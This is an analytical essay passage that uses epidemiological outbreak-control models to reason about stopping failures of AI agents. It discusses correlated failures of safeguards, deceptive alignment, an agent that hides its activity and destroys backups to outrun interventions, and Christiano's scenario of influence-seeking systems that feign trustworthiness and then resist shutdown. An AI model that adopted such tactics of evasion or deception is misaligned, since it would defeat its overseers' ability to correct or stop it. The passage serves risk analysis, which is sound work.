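Epidemiologists studied a similar problem after the 2003 outbreak of SARS, a respiratory disease that killed about 800 people before health authorities contained it. In *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable*, Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004) asked when two simple measures would be enough to control an outbreak: isolating people with symptoms, and tracing and quarantining their contacts.

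Two numbers largely determine the answer. R₀ is the average number of people whom one case infects in a population with no immunity. θ is the share of those infections that happen before the infected person has symptoms, or without any symptoms at all. If hospitals isolate a fraction ε of patients as soon as symptoms appear, each case infects on average

R₀ × (1 − ε + εθ)

others. With perfect isolation this is R₀ × θ, the number of people whom a case infects before anyone knows about it. Isolation alone then controls the outbreak if R₀ × θ is below 1.

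| Disease | R₀ | θ | Highest R₀ × θ | Expected effect of the measures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SARS | 2 to 4 | under 11% | 0.44 | Effective isolation is enough |
| Smallpox | 4 to 10 | up to 20% | 2 | Isolation and contact tracing together are enough |
| Pandemic influenza | under 21 | 30% to 50% | 10.5 | Very hard to control even with both |
| HIV | up to about 5 | over 80% | about 5 | Both would have done little early in the pandemic |

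The upper limit for influenza comes from an outbreak in a boys' boarding school, and a real pandemic strain could spread much less easily. But if SARS and influenza both had an R₀ of 3, then under perfect isolation each SARS case would still infect at most 0.33 others, and each influenza case 0.9 to 1.5. For most values in that range, influenza would keep spreading because so much of its transmission is hidden.

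R₀ counts infections per case, not per day, so it doesn't measure speed by itself. Fraser and colleagues put the doubling time at roughly ln(2) × G/(R₀ − 1), where G is the average time between one infection and the next. If R₀ is 3 for both diseases, and G is three days for influenza and about nine for SARS, influenza cases double about every day and SARS cases about every three days. HIV spreads far more slowly than either, but the measures would still have done little against it.

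Fraser and colleagues' main analysis assumes immediate isolation, so the doubling time has little effect. When isolation is delayed, they count every infection before it as part of θ. A delay that is harmless for one disease can then be decisive for another. By the time an office worker with influenza goes home at the end of the day, a substantial part of the disease's short infectious period has passed. SARS patients in Hong Kong often took two days or more to reach hospital, but they were probably most infectious later than that. Responding slowly and failing to see the problem both raise θ, so someone who knew only θ could not tell which had occurred.

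Later work on COVID-19 fits this account. *The relationship between controllability, optimal testing resource allocation, and incubation-latent period mismatch* suggests that spread before symptoms may explain why SARS was so much easier to control than COVID-19. In the simulations of *Five approaches to the suppression of SARS-CoV-2 without intensive social distancing*, testing could be slower when there was less hidden spread, and a sharp boundary separated minor transmission from a major epidemic.

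The comparison with AI agents is limited because a virus has no goal and does not look for a way round a quarantine, and because Fraser and colleagues' model contains no point of no return. The model is still an example of two factors jointly setting the threshold that decides an outcome.

Better detection can make adaptivity look higher than it is. According to *Time from Symptom Onset to Hospitalisation of Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19) Cases*, the hidden share of transmission should rise whenever the control of visible cases improves. Suppose that 40% of infections happen before symptoms and hospitals begin isolating 90% of patients as soon as they fall ill. Of the infections that still occur, 0.4/(0.4 + 0.06), or 87%, are hidden, although the virus has not changed. In the same way, a company that gets better at catching clumsy agents will see its remaining failures look more evasive,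 even if no agent has learned anything.

### Attempts that fail together

The least realistic assumption in the doubling model is that attempts fail independently. Fraser and colleagues similarly first treated isolation and contact tracing as independent, but a more realistic simulation showed that this overestimated the benefit of tracing, sometimes substantially. Tracers start from the patients whom hospitals have isolated, so when a hospital misses a patient, tracers also miss that patient's contacts.

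Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how the chance that all AI safeguards fail together depends on how correlated their failures are. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten fail together in one case in ten billion. If their failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together in 10% of cases, so nine of them add no protection.

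They then compared seven methods for training or designing safe AI systems against seven conditions that might make them fail. The cheap methods that fit easily into current practice, such as training a model on ratings from people or from another AI system, shared almost all their weaknesses, including deceptive alignment, in which a system pretends to have the goals its developers want. Dung and Mai call the analysis exploratory, and it rests on argument rather than tests of the methods in combination. It covers only safeguards put in place before a failure, but interventions during one could share weaknesses for similar reasons.

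In the slow failure, suppose that 10% of systems can evade every attempt and that q is 0.5 for the rest. The risk after eight attempts is

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5⁸ = 10.4%

and no number of further attempts can bring it below 10%. An analyst who knew only that 55% of first attempts fail, and assumed independence, would calculate 0.55⁸, or 0.8%. That is too low by a factor of 12, although the analyst has the failure rate exactly right.

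Each failed attempt raises the chance that the operator is facing a system that can evade everything. That chance is 10% before the first attempt, 47% after three failures and 78% after five. An operator who has failed three times should therefore try a different kind of intervention, preferably one that blocks something every route needs.

Repeated attempts can give false reassurance with automatic stops too. A device that tries to stop the cascade every five seconds gets about 120 attempts in the ten minutes of the fast cascade. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that all of them fail would be only 0.2%. But if the device fails because it measures the wrong thing, it will probably fail in the same way all 120 times.

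### Learning, and running out of fuel

The model also keeps q constant, although both sides may learn. In the slow failure, q might start at 0.5, and each failed attempt might teach the system enough to cut the next attempt's chance of success by a fifth. The eight attempts would then succeed with probabilities of 50%, 40%, 32% and so on, and the risk of catastrophe would be about 8% instead of 0.4%. Even an unlimited number of attempts would leave the risk at about 5%, because the later ones have almost no chance of success.

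If the operators learn instead, and each failed attempt cuts the next one's chance of failure by a fifth, the risk falls to less than one in 100,000. Eight attempts can therefore be nearly useless or almost certain to work, depending on who learns faster. Thapa and colleagues expect attackers who use AI to have the advantage in critical infrastructure, because defenders must wait for procurement, approval and safety checks. That seems likely if the failure is fast, but a slow failure leaves time for these steps.

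Success can also be temporary. The model ends a failure at the first intervention that works, but OpenAI's repair in July 2026 kept its agents off the internet for less than two days. In the model, such a repair would count as a delay, not a success.

Other errors make the model too pessimistic. Damage does not double forever. If a cascade stops on its own after seven doublings, damage peaks at 128 times its initial level, well short of the point of no return. The fast cascade is certain to end in catastrophe only because the model assumes it can double ten times. An intervention can also help without stopping the cascade. For example, a rate limit that lengthens the doubling time from seven hours to a day would turn the third case into the second and allow eight attempts instead of one.

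### Whether adaptivity brings the other factors with it

So far, only one factor has changed at a time. A capable goal-seeker might change all of them at once, because it could have reasons to hide and to make its results hard to undo.

The rows below show how much this matters for the slow failure with q = 0.5. In the second row, the agent hides its activity for five days, so the first attempt comes on day 7.5. In the third, it destroys backups, so the point of no return is only five doublings away.

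| What the agent does | Attempts in time | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 8 | 0.4% |
| Hides for five days | 3 | 12.5% |
| Destroys backups | 3 | 12.5% |
| Both | 0 | 100% |

In every row, the agent is equally bad at getting round an intervention that reaches it, but when it does both, it never has to get round one. An investigator would record that the failure was too fast for the responders and that the harm was permanent, and might never list adaptivity as a cause. That possible omission is the best argument that adaptivity matters more than a count of cases would suggest.

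Cotton-Barratt and colleagues make a related point about the last of their three layers. They say an actor trying to reach everybody can anticipate people's survival plans and respond to them, whereas an impact winter cannot. They also acknowledge that their formula leaves out interactions between layers.

Adaptivity need not have these effects, though. An agent has a reason to hide from people only if it expects them to interfere. The agents of July 2026 barely hid from people, and the PocketOS agent was not trying to keep the data deleted. A weak goal-seeker may raise q a little and leave the other factors unchanged.

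Systems with no goal of their own can also delay detection and make recovery harder. Woods (2025), a presentation on what happens when AI agents misbehave, reports that one automated system in an aircraft can obscure another's misbehaviour and, by compensating for it, bring the aircraft into an unusual state from which the crew find it even harder to recover. For example, an autopilot with no intent to deceive might correct for a fault without alerting the crew until it reaches the limit of what it can do, and then return control to them when the aircraft is close to stalling.

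Thapa and colleagues describe the sources of risk in infrastructure as "analytically distinct but operationally coupled". In their example, an attacker corrupts a document that an electricity company's AI assistant consults. The assistant recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action, and a hurried operator accepts it. Other tools then reuse the false information, which delays containment and complicates recovery. The attacker has a goal, but after the first step the failure spreads mainly through ordinary dependence on shared information. Evidence for couplings like this is limited. Only 23 of the 226 sources dealt with how AI failures spread between systems, compared with 157 on new capabilities for attack and defence.

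The factors are therefore separate but not independent. A capable goal-seeker could deliberately push several of them in the harmful direction at once, whereas an autopilot does so only by accident.

### Christiano's breakdown of automation

Paul Christiano, who doubted that competition alone would lead to disaster, had earlier described a catastrophe that combines all three factors. Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, starts from the way developers train AI systems, which is to try many variations and keep those that perform well. A system that wants influence would also perform well, since doing so is a good way to be given more of it. The scenario then goes roughly like this:

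1. Influence-seeking systems make themselves useful and appear harmless. If people give more responsibility to systems that seem trustworthy, seeming trustworthy becomes the best strategy for getting it.
2. Some systems fail visibly. An automated company might take its customers' money and disappear, for example. People deal with these failures, perhaps so well that they never get a medium-sized warning.
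3. Society comes to depend on automation so heavily that it could not recover if much of it failed together.
4. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack makes a few systems behave in unintended ways. This disturbs others, and the failures spread rapidly.
5. The influence-seeking systems no longer gain by cooperating, because they now care more about their position after the breakdown.

An ordinary accident might look the same at first, but Christiano thinks that after this breakdown people would face powerful systems that they probably could not get rid of. Adaptivity thus makes the breakdown permanent. Speed matters less, because he thinks people could also lose control without any visible disaster. For instance, military leaders might give an order and find that nobody carried it out.

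In the model, q is low until the breakdown and then rises for every system at once. Suppose interventions normally fail half the time but 95% of the time during a breakdown, and one in ten serious failures happens during a breakdown. With eight attempts to intervene in each failure, the average risk of catastrophe is about 7%, and 95% of catastrophes happen during breakdowns. Years of successful interventions in calm periods would give little warning of this.

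Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, questioned the fifth step. He argued that the systems with the most influence would also have the most to lose from a breakdown, so they might police each other. He pointed out that every world leader could launch a coup on the same day, and countries might not recover, but that this doesn't make such coups likely. Wei Dai, a frequent writer on AI risk, replied that such things can happen without close coordination, as when many military commanders in early twentieth-century China became warlords at around the same time. Ngo thought that coordination would be difficult for systems about as powerful as today's companies and fairly easy for systems as powerful as countries.

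Christiano's median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. Ngo later reread the essay and lowered his confidence in the scenario because it was too vague about which shocks people could recover from. He asked whether AI systems would need to control armed forces to make a breakdown permanent, or whether controlling basic infrastructure would be enough. He also asked how well the systems would have to cooperate to keep people from shutting them down one at a time.
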